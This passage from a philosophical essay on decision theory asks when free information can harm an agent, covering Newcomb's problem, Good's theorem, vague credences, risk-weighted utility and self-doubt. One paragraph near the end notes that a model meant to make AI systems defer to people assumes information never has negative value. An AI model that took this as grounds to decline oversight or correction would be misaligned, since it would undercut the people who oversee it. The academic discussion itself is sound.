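She does best not to look if ignorance is a complete defence, and to look if it isn't. Her information about the car is the same in both cases, and only the courts' reaction to her ignorance differs.

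Courts in many countries bring about this change through the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which they treat a person who deliberately avoided confirming a strong suspicion much as if she had known. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He had noticed the compartment but said he didn't know what was in it. The appeals court upheld his conviction, reasoning that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge.

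In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court set out two requirements for willful blindness. The defendant must believe that a fact is very likely true, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy.

Both requirements leave gaps. A courier who thinks there is a 20% chance that she is carrying drugs may not believe it probable enough to qualify, although 20% is a serious risk to take with other people's lives. It can also be unclear what counts as a deliberate step. Kornhauser asks whether a student who fills her timetable with psychology and economics, and never considers physics, has chosen to be ignorant of physics. Likewise, a manager who taught her staff years ago not to bring her bad news may no longer have a specific suspicion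 to avoid confirming. She has the same excuse as someone who was honestly unaware, and it is much harder to prove that she arranged her ignorance.

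## When looking is evidence of a worse prospect

The courts react after a courier has chosen not to look in the car, but someone who could predict that choice might react beforehand. Looking would then be evidence of what that person had already done, without having caused it. Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, calls such acts symptomatic. For example, visiting a heart specialist is evidence of heart trouble but doesn't cause it. Decision theorists disagree about whether this kind of evidence should count when choosing an act, and the answer affects whether free information can do harm.

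### Newcomb's problem

The standard example comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous in 1969. A woman faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or both. Yesterday a reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

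| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to evidential decision theory, she should rate each act by what it indicates, using the probability that the box is full given that she does the act. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600,000. Taking both is worth 0.4 × $1,001,000 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $401,000, so she should take one. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) gives 50.05% as the accuracy above which evidential theory favours one box.

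According to causal decision theory, she should rate each act by what it causes. Nothing she does now can change what is in the box, so she should use the same credence that it is full when she rates each act. Whatever that credence is, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more. She should therefore take both, however good the predictor is.

People who take one box tend to end up richer, and evidential theorists count this as a reason to do so. Causal theorists reply that these people were lucky to walk into a room with a million dollars in it, and that they left $1,000 behind.

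### Looking into the opaque box

Now suppose she may look into the opaque box for free before choosing, and the predictor knew she could. If she sees the million, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If she sees that the box is empty, taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. On either theory, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. A nearly perfect predictor will have foreseen this and left the box empty, so she will almost certainly get $1,000. If she takes only the opaque box, without looking, she can expect about $1,000,000.

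An evidential agent should therefore refuse to look. In a version from *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024), the experimenters will reveal the contents unless she pays them $1, and she should pay.

Wells, in *Evidence and Rationalization*, works out the case in which the predictor is right only 60% of the time:

| | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Chance that it is full | Expected value |
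|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box without looking | $1,000,000 | $0 | 0.6 | $600,000 |
| She looks, then takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | 0.4 | $401,000 |

The table also shows where the proof of Good's theorem goes wrong. Looking gets her $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty, and the last step of the proof infers that looking must be better on average. That follows only if both averages use the same probability that the box is full. For an evidential agent they don't, because her looking is a sign that the box is empty.

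Wolfgang Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* shows how badly the proof's formula can mislead her. Suppose she is sure that she will take one box without looking. She is then almost certain that the box is full, so the formula gives looking a value of nearly $1,001,000. But a person who looks can expect about $1,000.

A causal agent, by contrast, neither gains nor loses by looking, because she would take both boxes anyway and looking can't remove the money.

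### Is evidential theory to blame?

One way to defend Good's theorem is to blame evidential theory for this result. The philosopher David Lewis complained that evidential theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". If he is right, this example doesn't count against the theorem, because a rational agent would have no reason to refuse to look.

Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis about evidential theory but don't think Newcomb's problem proves his point. The agent who pays $1 not to know what is in the box avoids bad news, but she also prevents herself from later making a choice she now thinks is a mistake, much as the student did by skipping the practice test.

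A different example is meant to support Lewis. John's captors have flipped a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. They show him a light twice and erase his memory in between. The light is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails, and green 90% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. He knows he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

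John now sees a red light. If he is someone who pays, he may already have rigged this light, so it is weaker evidence that the coin landed tails. In a version for which Isaacs and Levinstein give exact figures, his credence that he will be tortured is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 87% if he does. So according to evidential theory, he should pay, as long as he minds torture far more than losing a dollar. But paying can't change how the coin landed. It only makes his evidence worse, and the only later decision it affects is whether to pay again.

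Wells has another objection, based on a case in which looking is permitted. A woman may take box A or box B, and a coin toss has determined which one contains $100. A predictor has set a red switch and a green switch according to where the money is and which box he expected her to take. She can look at one switch first. Evidential theory will favour box A if she looks at the red switch and box B if she looks at the green one, whether the switch is on or off. Before she looks, every option is worth $50 to her. She can therefore choose which box the theory will recommend by choosing which switch to look at, which makes its recommendation hard to take seriously.

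These examples give some reason to reject evidential theory. But rejecting it isn't enough to save Good's theorem because, as Wells notes, Maher showed that declining free observations can also be rational under causal theory.

### Which states to use

Another reply is that the Newcomb example misdescribes the possible states of the world. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* lists among the theorem's conditions that acts and states are independent, but for an evidential agent, "the box is full" isn't independent of what she does.

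Schwarz points out that she could instead use the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". Her choice of boxes is no evidence about which of these is true. Taking one box is then worth 0.6 × $1,000,000 + 0.4 × $0 = $600,000, and taking both is worth 0.6 × $1,000 + 0.4 × $1,001,000 = $401,000, the same as before. So looking still costs her $199,000 even though these states are independent of her acts.

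Skyrms therefore requires more of the states. They must be causal preconditions of the decision, such as what is in the box. The agent must also value each outcome the same whatever she learns. Finally, she must learn only about which state she is in, so that the chances of each outcome given her act and that state don't change. Skyrms argues that under these conditions Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory, even when acts have uncertain results.

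This explains why looking into the opaque box is harmless on causal theory. But it won't persuade an evidential agent, because she doesn't accept that only causes should count. Schwarz also doubts that the argument works even within causal theory, and offers two examples against it. In both, the states are already the contents of boxes, which the agent can't affect.

### Rain

In Schwarz's first example, a woman must choose between a black box and a white box. Before choosing, she can look out of the window to see whether it is raining. The weather has nothing to do with the boxes, but a reliable predictor has filled them according to whether he expected her to look:

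| | Black box | White box |
|---|---|---|
| He predicted that she would look | $1 | $0 |
| He predicted that she wouldn't look | $0 | $2 |

She starts out 50% confident of each prediction. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, which is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1 to her, compared with $0.50 for the black one. If she looks, she will become confident that he predicted she would look, and will take the black box. That box is worth only $0.50 by her present credences, so she should not look, on causal theory.

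A causal agent values looking at $0.50, even though a person who looks is almost sure to get $1. When she decides whether to look, she ignores what her looking would indicate, but once she has looked, she uses that evidence to choose a box. Before looking, she therefore expects that looking would lead her to make a choice she currently considers worse.

At the window she learns what the weather is like, and she also learns that she has looked. The proof leaves out the second fact, but it is the one that changes her choice of box, and whether it is true depends on her. In the farmer's case, the probability of each answer was the same whether or not she asked her neighbour.

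Evidential theory also recommends not looking here. If the predictor is nearly always right, people who look get about $1 and people who don't get about $2. So this example can't be blamed on evidential theory.

### Middle Knowledge

The second example again has a black box and a white box. A psychologist has worked out which one the woman would take if she had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. Somebody who saw the psychologist place the dollar gives the woman a note naming the box it is in. She is 90% confident that the note is true.

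She should leave it unread. She can then expect to get $1, because she will take whichever box the psychologist expected her to take. If she reads it, she will take the box it names, which is worth $0.90.

Here the mistake comes earlier in the proof, in the step that equates the value of choosing now with that of the best single act. Suppose she has no idea which box she will take, but is sure that it will contain the dollar. Choosing now is then worth $1 to her, and the note lowers that by $0.10. But each box, considered separately, has an even chance of holding the dollar, so taking the black one and taking the white one are each worth $0.50. By the proof's method, choosing now would therefore be worth only $0.50, and the note would add $0.40.

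Both examples require an unusually good judge of character, so they are unlikely to arise in practice. They still show that causal theory alone doesn't guarantee that free information is harmless.

### Making an act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow think a principle close to Good's theorem is safer: a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so freely. She doesn't have to learn the answer herself.

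Suppose she is going to bet on heads or tails, and a computer can place the bet for her according to whether it rains tomorrow. She can give it any of four instructions:

1. Bet on heads whether or not it rains.
2. Bet on heads if it rains and on tails if it doesn't.
3. Bet on tails if it rains and on heads if it doesn't.
4. Bet on tails whether or not it rains.

The first and last are the bets she could have made without the computer, so, like Savage's shopper with the grapes, she gains options and loses none. But this argument requires only that she can rank her options consistently, not that she maximizes expected utility.

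On this account, looking first is rational only when it makes an agent's act depend on the answer in the way the agent now thinks best. Ahmed and Salow give two examples where it doesn't.

The first is a clock with one hand and no markings. The hand can point in any of 60 directions, which we can number from 0 to 59. A woman who looks at it can judge the direction only to within one position. If the hand points to 53, she can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so she becomes about 67% confident that the number is even, when it is odd. If the number is even, she becomes equally confident that it is odd.

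She can bet on odd or even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Without looking, she thinks each bet is worth 50 cents, so she buys neither. If she looks, she will think one of them is worth 67 cents and buy it, and it will always lose. A machine that read the clock exactly and bought the right bet would make her 40 cents every time.

She could avoid the loss if she knew exactly what she had learned. Only one position leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, so she could infer that the hand points to 53. But Ahmed and Salow argue that her eyesight isn't good enough for her to know whether she has narrowed the positions to 52 to 54 or to 53 to 55.

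They describe a variation in which it wouldn't help her to notice which bet she feels like buying and buy the other. She sees the hand for slightly longer when it points to an odd number, long enough to read the number exactly, but she can't detect the extra time. She becomes certain that the number is odd when it is odd, and 67% confident that it is odd when it is even. She always wants to bet on odd, so she learns nothing from wanting to. Half the time she wins 40 cents and half the time she loses 60, for an average loss of 10 cents.

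The example depends on how perception works. If a glance left her 80% confident of the true position and 10% confident of each neighbouring one, she would do better to look. The problem arises only if she gives each neighbouring position a credence above 25%. Ahmed and Salow reply that "look before you leap" was supposed to be obvious, and that it isn't obvious that nobody sees in this way. That reply is enough for their purpose, though it doesn't show that anyone has lost money like this.

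Their second example is a lottery that draws a number from 1 to 100. It involves two separate choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D, with prizes in millions of dollars:

| | Number 1 | Numbers 2 to 11 | Numbers 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B but D to C. Nobody who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences, because C and D are A and B with the same million added for the numbers 12 to 100. Suppose a woman has both preferences and can find out whether the number is above 11 before she chooses.

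If the number is above 11, the options in each pair pay the same. If it is 11 or below, A is the same as C, and B is the same as D. If she would then take the chance of 5 million, she would choose C over D. If she would take the certain million, she would choose B over A. Either way, in one of the two choices, looking could lead her to an option she now thinks worse, so she does better not to look.

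A computer that chose for her according to whether the number was above 11 would do no such harm. When choosing between C and D, for instance, she could tell it to pick D in either case. The computer would follow the preferences she has now, whereas if she looks, she will choose by the preferences she has later.

Neither example involves a predictor, but the principle fits Newcomb's problem well. If a machine could choose for an evidential agent according to what was in the opaque box, she could tell it to take only the opaque box, whether that box was full or empty. If she looks for herself, she will take both boxes in either case, which she thinks is the wrong policy.

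The principle still relies heavily on the word "freely". A predictor could put less money in the boxes of anyone he expected to use such a machine. Ahmed and Salow could say that using the machine would then not be free, but, as with the spoiled novel, the agent would have to know about the penalty before she could tell that it wasn't.

### Settling the policy in advance

An agent who could bind herself to a choice wouldn't need a machine. In Newcomb's problem, she could firmly decide to take only the opaque box, whatever she saw inside, and then look. The predictor would foresee this too, so she could expect about $1,000,000, just as if she hadn't looked. Looking would be harmless but useless, since she would ignore what she saw.

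Keeping to the policy would be hard. She would have to turn down $1,000 with the million in plain view, or take only an empty box if the predictor had made a mistake. According to both evidential and causal decision theory, she should break her resolution at that point if she can.

On some other theories, she should keep to it. Isaacs and Levinstein describe cohesive decision theory, on which, roughly, an agent should do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do before anyone made any predictions. On functional decision theory, she should think of her choice as the result of a procedure that the predictor has also used or modelled, and ask which result would be best in both places. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) discusses the related suggestion that she should take seriously the possibility that she is a figure in the predictor's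 mind, in which case her choice could help cause the box to be full.

A policy also solves the problem of the note, because the woman can pick a box before reading it. If she picks white, she has excellent evidence that the dollar is in the white box, and a note that is right only 90% of the time shouldn't change her mind. The note harms her only if she reads it while still undecided.

Maher proved more generally that, under causal theory, making a free observation is never worse than declining it if the agent can control her future choices. In Rain, she could look out of the window and take the white box anyway. By her present credences, this plan is worth $1, the same as not looking.

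But if the predictor is reliable, he will have foreseen her looking and left the white box empty. People who look and keep to this policy therefore usually get nothing, while those who look and switch to the black box get $1. Maher's result shows that a causal agent who can bind herself has no reason, by her own reckoning, to refuse to look, but she may still do worse than someone who refuses.

Binding herself works better in Newcomb's problem because the predictor responds only to how many boxes she takes. In Rain he responds to whether she looks, so nothing she resolves to do after looking can affect whether the $2 is in the white box.

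## Agents with other attitudes to risk, vague probabilities or doubts about their own reasoning

Good's theorem applies to an agent who has an exact credence in every relevant possibility, maximizes expected utility and is certain she will conditionalize. Few people fit that description. Someone who departs from it in just one way may have a reason to refuse free information, even if nobody predicts her choices or reacts to what she knows. This may show either that rational people sometimes prefer ignorance or that she isn't fully rational, and the answer may differ from one departure to another.

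### A coin and an unknown proposition

Someone offers a woman a bet on a fair coin. She wins 3 if it lands heads and loses 1 if it lands tails, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 to her. Let X be a proposition she has no evidence about, for instance that a certain distant planet has rings. Decision theorists represent her vague, or imprecise, credence in X by a set of exact ones, in this case every number from 0 to 1.

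Before betting, she can learn for free whether "heads" and X have the same truth value. Suppose she learns that they do. The coin then landed heads if and only if X is true, so if her credence in X had been 0.9, her credence in heads would now be 0.9 too. Since her credence in X covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so does her new credence in heads. If she learns instead that the truth values differ, her credence in heads becomes one minus her credence in X, which covers the same range. Either answer therefore changes her credence in heads from exactly 0.5 to completely vague, an effect decision theorists call dilation.

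After dilation, the expected value of the bet could be anything from −1 to 3. A cautious agent might judge each option by its lowest possible expected value, a rule known as gamma-maximin. She would then refuse the bet, since its lowest expected value is −1 and refusing is worth 0. She can foresee this, so learning first is worth 0 to her while betting now is worth 1, and she would pay up to 1 not to learn. Bradley and Steele get the same result when the bet is on the colour of a marble drawn from one of two urns. The agent knows that the urns hold ten black and ten white marbles between them, but not how the colours are divided. Learning which urn the marble comes from makes her credence in black completely vague.

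Wheeler gives an example in which the information seems even more harmless. He puts the probability that Germany will win the next World Cup anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. A bet pays €1 if a fair coin lands heads and Germany wins, or if it lands tails and Germany doesn't. Otherwise it loses €1. The chance of winning the bet is exactly one half whatever Germany's prospects are, so its expected value is zero, which is better than the only alternative, paying 50 cents. But once a cautious agent sees how the coin landed, her chance of winning could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The lowest expected value of the bet is now 0.1 − 0.9 = −€0.80, so she pays the 50 cents, whichever way the coin landed. Wheeler concludes that even Bayesians, who reason by probabilities, can gain from having less information.

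A critic could blame the decision rule rather than the vague credence. The woman with the first coin would accept the bet now, yet she knows that she will refuse it after either answer. By the sure-thing principle, under which Savage's businessman should not wait for the election, she should either refuse the bet now or accept it after either answer. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant, because this avoids dilation. If she could learn the answer and still bet as though the chance of heads were one half, she would have no reason to avoid learning it.

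But many people prefer known chances to unknown ones, and it isn't obvious that they are wrong. Pettigrew discusses an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People preferred to bet on red rather than black, but they preferred to bet on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". In both choices they took the bet whose chance of winning they knew.

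Suppose a woman is about to bet on "black or yellow", which has a known chance of two thirds. She can first find out whether the ball is yellow, and then switch to "red or yellow" if she likes. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, she has to choose between red and black. There might be no black balls, so if she follows the cautious rule she will switch to red. Finding out would turn her bet into one on "red or yellow", which might have only a one in three chance of winning, so by her own standards she has good reason not to find out.

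### Permitting ignorance without requiring it

Bradley and Steele compare an agent with vague credences to a committee whose members each have exact ones. In the example of the coin and the planet, a member who is certain of X would want to learn the answer if she could decide alone. She would bet if the truth values were the same and refuse if they differed, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. A member certain that X is false would do the reverse and also expect 1.5. Good's theorem applies to each of them separately. But they decide as a committee, and they all vote against learning because they know that the committee's cautious rule will make it refuse the bet after either answer.

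A less demanding rule excludes an option only if every member rates some other option higher. After either answer the members disagree, so the committee may bet or refuse. The member who is certain of X can't predict which it will do:

| What the committee does after learning | Value to a member certain of X |
|---|---|
| Bets only if the truth values are the same | 1.5 |
| Bets either way | 1 |
| Refuses either way | 0 |
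| Bets only if the truth values differ | −0.5 |

Betting without learning is worth 1 to her, which falls within this range. She therefore can't rank learning as better or worse, and the rule permits either choice. It even permits her to pay a small sum to avoid learning.

Bradley and Steele prove that this rule never *requires* an agent to refuse free information. After each possible answer, the rule still permits the act that any given member would choose alone. The committee might therefore act exactly as she would, which by Good's theorem is at least as good as not learning. So no member can be sure that learning is worse.

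They think that vague credences can be rational and that every plausible rule for acting on them sometimes permits paying to avoid free evidence. They therefore give up the idea that such payments are always irrational, and claim only that rationality never requires them. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, by contrast, object to theories that allow for a dislike of unknown chances, partly because those theories also justify avoiding information.

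The compromise succeeds partly because the rule is so permissive. It can't require the woman to stay ignorant, but it also doesn't settle whether she should bet once she has learned the answer. The cautious rule gives definite guidance but requires her to stay ignorant. Under either rule, people with vague credences lose the guarantee that Good's theorem gives to people with exact ones.

### Caring about more than the average

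Someone with exact credences may also refuse free information if she dislikes risk in a particular way. Expected utility theory already allows for the caution of the farmers who insured each other against floods, to whom extra wealth mattered less the more they had. The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that a rational person may also dislike risk in utility itself, and prefer a safe 40 units to a gamble that averages 50. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, depends on the chance of getting something better than a given outcome as well as the chance of that outcome, as Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains. An agent values a gamble as follows:

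1. She starts with the worst outcome, since she is sure to get at least that.
2. She takes the step up to the next best outcome and finds p, her chance of doing at least that well.
3. She multiplies the size of the step by R(p), where R is a function that expresses her attitude to risk, and adds the result to her total.
4. She repeats this for each further step.

If R(p) = p, this gives ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p², she is cautious and gives an even chance of an improvement a weight of only 1/4 rather than 1/2.

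Suppose the farmer is cautious in this way, still with barley worth 40, saffron worth 100 or nothing, and a credence of 0.3 that the soil suits saffron. A free soil test is right 85% of the time. If it comes out positive, her credence rises to about 0.71, and saffron is worth 0.71² × 100, or about 50, so she will plant it. If it comes out negative, she will plant barley. Before the test, her prospects are:

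| | Chance of making 0 | Chance of making 40 | Chance of making 100 | Ordinary expected utility | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She plants barley without testing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| She tests, then plants what seems best | 0.105 | 0.64 | 0.255 | 51.1 | 35.9 |

The last figure comes from 0 + 0.895² × 40 + 0.255² × 60. The test would be worth 11.1 units to an ordinary farmer, but this farmer is about 4 units better off without it. She minds that a false positive could leave her with nothing when barley guarantees her 40. She would still accept her neighbour's survey, which is never wrong, because it guarantees her 40 and gives her a 0.3 chance of 60 more. She values that at 40 + 0.3² × 60 = 45.4.

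Buchak's theory also allows the preferences of the lottery player who took a certain million in one choice and gambled on five million in the other. Suppose nothing, one million and five million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and R(p) = p². In the first choice, the certain million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. In the second, where neither option is certain, a 10% chance of five million is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, which beats an 11% chance of one million, worth 0.11² = 0.0121. Much of the theory's appeal is that it makes sense of this pair of choices.

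Bradley and Steele point to a general result about the principle of independence, and the farmer's refusal is an instance of it. According to this principle, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble that might give her A to an otherwise identical gamble that might give her B. An agent who reverses her preference in such a case will sometimes pay to avoid free evidence, provided she can rank all her options and foresees her own later choices. Buchak therefore can't solve the problem just by choosing a different curve for R.

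Critics of the theory, including Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, have argued that only people who maximize ordinary expected utility are rational. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that their arguments fail. But she has also acknowledged that the negative value of information is a serious drawback of her theory.

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be epistemically commendable, meaning that it can be good conduct in an inquirer and not just practically useful. Suppose that the farmer has no field to plant and only wants her beliefs to be accurate. The soil test would probably make them more accurate, but a false result would make them less accurate than they are now. If caution about money is reasonable, it is hard to explain why it would be unreasonable for her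 to be cautious about accuracy and skip the test.

Someone who is sure that a good inquirer never turns down free evidence can instead conclude that Buchak's kind of caution is irrational. Campbell-Moore and Salow show that we can't both accept that principle and count the caution as rational. But the lottery preferences are common enough that giving up the caution is not easy.

*Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance*, by Kinney and Bright (2021), uses Buchak's theory to explain why members of privileged groups might decline free and accurate information about social inequality. Many organizations run diversity training on the assumption that people will accept such information, and Good's theorem seems to support that assumption. But people who are cautious in Buchak's sense may do better, by their own standards, to avoid the information. A simpler explanation is that they find it unwelcome,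 as did the voters who avoided hearing the other side.

### Doubting one's own reasoning

The student skipped her practice test because she expected a low score to weaken her will. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* describes an agent, Ann, who has no such weakness but doesn't fully trust her reasoning. Ann maximizes ordinary expected utility and has exact credences.

Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. A bet on either heads or tails wins $1 if correct and loses $2 if not, so each bet is worth −$0.50, and she plans not to bet. She can watch the first toss before deciding. The first toss is no evidence about the second, but she knows that people often commit the gambler's fallacy and think that tails is "due" after heads. If she did this, she might become 90% confident of tails. She would then bet on tails, because the bet would seem to be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2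 = $0.70. By her present credences, it would still be worth −$0.50. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that she would make this mistake, watching the toss costs her 5 cents on average and can't benefit her.

In Neth's second example, the coin may be biased and Ann has no idea which way, so the first toss is useful. This addresses a possible objection to the first example, that Ann turned down nothing of value because the first toss was irrelevant. After seeing heads, she ought to be two thirds confident that the next toss will also be heads. She can make a small bet, which wins or loses $1, or a large one, which wins $2 or loses $10. If she doesn't watch the first toss, no bet has an expected gain above zero.

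If she watches and conditionalizes, she will make the small bet on a repeat of the first result, for an expected gain of about 33 cents. If she instead overreacts and becomes 95% confident of a repeat, the large bet will seem worth $1.40 and the small one only $0.90, so she will make the large one. By her present credences, the large bet is worth 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 10 = −$2. (Neth makes her 90% confident, but at that figure the two bets tie.) If she thinks there is a 5% chance of overreacting, watching is still worth about 22 cents. If she thinks the chance is more than one in seven, she should look away.

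Ann refuses because she thinks she might make one of these mistakes, even if she never does. Neth argues that everyone should admit this possibility, since a stroke could damage anyone's reasoning and psychologists have found that people regularly misjudge probabilities. If Ann were certain that she would always conditionalize, and did so, no evidence could reduce that certainty, not even the news that she had just taken a drug that encourages the gambler's fallacy. She can still accept that she ought to conditionalize and plan to do so, just as a runner can plan to finish a race while knowing that she may not.

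Neth proves that even the slightest doubt of this kind makes free information harmful in some possible decision. The proof uses a bet that would look good to the agent if she made a mistake but is bad by the credences she ought to have. It assumes that her mistakes have no systematic connection with which act is really best, since otherwise an unjustified hunch might help her. On the same assumption, doubts about her reasoning can never make information more valuable.

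These examples don't show that people should usually avoid information. Ann may never face the harmful decision, and in the second example a small doubt left most of the benefit. Still, some familiar choices look like hers. A patient may prefer not to see a blood marker that has risen but is still normal, because she might mistake a random change for a trend and ask for needless tests. An investor may avoid checking her shares every day so that small losses don't tempt her to sell. Neth suggests that we may also avoid true information from people who have selected it to manipulate us. The firm creationist who expected clever arguments to talk her into a mistake had a reason of this kind.

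Neth presents this as a plausible but unproven explanation of such behaviour. Someone who avoids a blood test may simply dread the result. But a patient who feared her own overreaction would probably agree to the test if a doctor she trusted offered to look at the figures and decide what to do, while one who dreaded the news might still refuse if she had to hear it.

Any physical reasoner can malfunction, and Neth notes that this includes AI systems. A 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and others, meant to ensure that AI systems defer to people, relies on information never having negative value. For a system that doubted its own reasoning, information might sometimes have negative value.

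### Free information as a test of rationality

Another exception arises when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose someone picks two positive whole numbers independently, and a woman considers every number equally likely. She must give each number a probability of zero, because infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than one, yet she is certain that some number will come up. Her credences are only finitely additive, which means that they add up in the ordinary way over finitely many possibilities but not over infinitely many. She thinks that the second number is as likely as the first to be the larger. But if she learns the first number, whatever it is, she will become certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many numbers are smaller than the first and infinitely many are larger. She would then accept a bet that wins 1 if the second is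 larger and loses 3 if it isn't. Before learning the first number, she values that bet at −1, so she would pay up to 1 not to learn it. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed that finitely additive credences can lead people to refuse free information in this way.

In a passage that Neth quotes, they ask whether a theory of rational choice should ever require or permit people to pay not to see free data. If it shouldn't, the only acceptable theory they know of is standard Bayesian decision theory, with a single set of exact credences that add up even in infinite cases. In 1988 the economist Peter Wakker similarly argued that people who violate independence are irrational because they will sometimes refuse free information. On this view, the cautious bettor and the cautious farmer fail a test that an ordinary expected utility maximizer passes.

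Neth replies that the ordinary maximizer passes only if she is certain that she will conditionalize. Ann isn't certain, and she refuses free information while following the standard theory perfectly. So refusing free information doesn't by itself show that someone is irrational, and defenders of the standard theory can't simply use such refusals against their rivals.

They could, however, propose a narrower standard, under which a rational person should not need protection from a later self who wants the same things, knows more and reasons perfectly. Such a need does seem odd. Ann meets this standard because she is protecting herself against a mistake, and would gladly watch the coin if she could trust her later reasoning. The cautious farmer fails it because she expects no mistake. She declines the test to stop herself from planting saffron after a positive result, which her own theory would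 then recommend. The bettor who follows the cautious rule also fails.

The farmer could answer that her attitude to risk is part of what she wants, and that the test wrongly treats it as a flaw in how she pursues her aims. She wants a good harvest, but she also wants to avoid any real chance of ending up with nothing, and planting barley without the soil test gives her that security. If her caution is one of her aims, instrumental rationality takes it as given, and ignorance serves her. If it is only a method of choosing means to a good harvest, it can be criticised, and one could begin by objecting that it gives her a 4-unit reason to refuse a free and mostly accurate soil test.

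## Information that changes what the agent wants

The cautious farmer distrusted what she would do after a positive test, but she wanted the same harvest before and after it. Good's theorem applies only if the agent, whatever she learns, will keep pursuing the aim by which she now judges the information.

Suppose a campaigner wants to save as much forest as possible and expects to save 100 acres. A logger offers to tell her which woods his company will fell next, and with that information she could save 110. But he would also tell her about his town, where every family lives off timber. She might then want to protect the town instead, in which case she would save only the 5 acres she has already paid for.

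The proof relied on the agent still being able to make the choice she would have made in ignorance. The campaigner could still run her old campaign after the conversation, but she might no longer want to. Judged by her current aim, that would be a loss, even if she were content afterwards.

### How likely a change has to be

Let V be what she achieves without learning, and g what learning adds if her aim stays the same. Let q be the probability that learning changes her aim, and L what she still achieves if it does. V, g and L are measured in acres saved, because that is what she cares about when she decides.

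1. If she doesn't learn, she gets V.
2. If she learns, she gets V + g with probability 1 − q and L with probability q, which averages (1 − q) × (V + g) + q × L.
3. The second amount is larger than the first when g is greater than q × (V + g − L).
4. Learning therefore pays when q is below g / (V + g − L).

With V = 100, g = 10 and L = 5, the threshold is 10/105, or about 9.5%. If the logger has a 5% chance of winning her over, listening gives her an average of 104.75 acres. If the chance is 20%, the average falls to 89, and she should change the subject.

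| | V | g | L | Learning pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 100 | 10 | 5 | 9.5% |
| She has more to lose | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 1.0% |
| She has more to learn | 100 | 50 | 5 | 34.5% |
| She would half-heartedly carry on | 100 | 10 | 80 | 33.3% |
| She would help to fell 100 acres | 100 | 10 | −100 | 4.8% |

A bigger cause doesn't by itself call for more caution, since the threshold would still be 9.5% if all three amounts were ten times as large. The threshold falls when she has more to lose for the same gain. If L were above V, a changed aim would do her present aim no harm, and she should listen whatever q is. The preacher who risked losing interest in converts had a threshold of about 4.8%, far below the 30% chance that the book would convince him.

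Only a change in what she wants for its own sake counts towards q. If she learned that a wood was about to burn down anyway and turned to another one, she would have changed her plans but not her aim. She would find q hard to estimate, because she would have to know how she would respond to stories she hasn't heard.

### A later self who would misuse the knowledge

An agent's wants can also change just because time passes. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, consider someone who gives extra weight to the present, like the student who skipped her practice test, and can't control what she will do later. She can find out for free how harmful some pleasure is, but her later self will have that information too.

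Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues (2022), in *Information Nudges and Self-Control*, give a short version of the model. Suppose a woman can smoke today and tomorrow. Each day's smoking gives her 100 units of pleasure at once, and with probability r it causes an illness worth −300 two days later. On any day, she counts everything that comes later at half its value.

On any given day, she values smoking that day at 100 − 0.5 × 300 × r, or 100 − 150r, so she smokes whenever r is below 2/3. But today she values smoking on both days at 150 − 300r, because tomorrow's pleasure counts only half. She prefers that to giving up altogether only if r is below 1/2. If r is between 1/2 and 2/3, she would rather give up than smoke on both days, but she smokes on both. Her favourite plan is to smoke today and stop tomorrow, but tomorrow she will want to smoke again.

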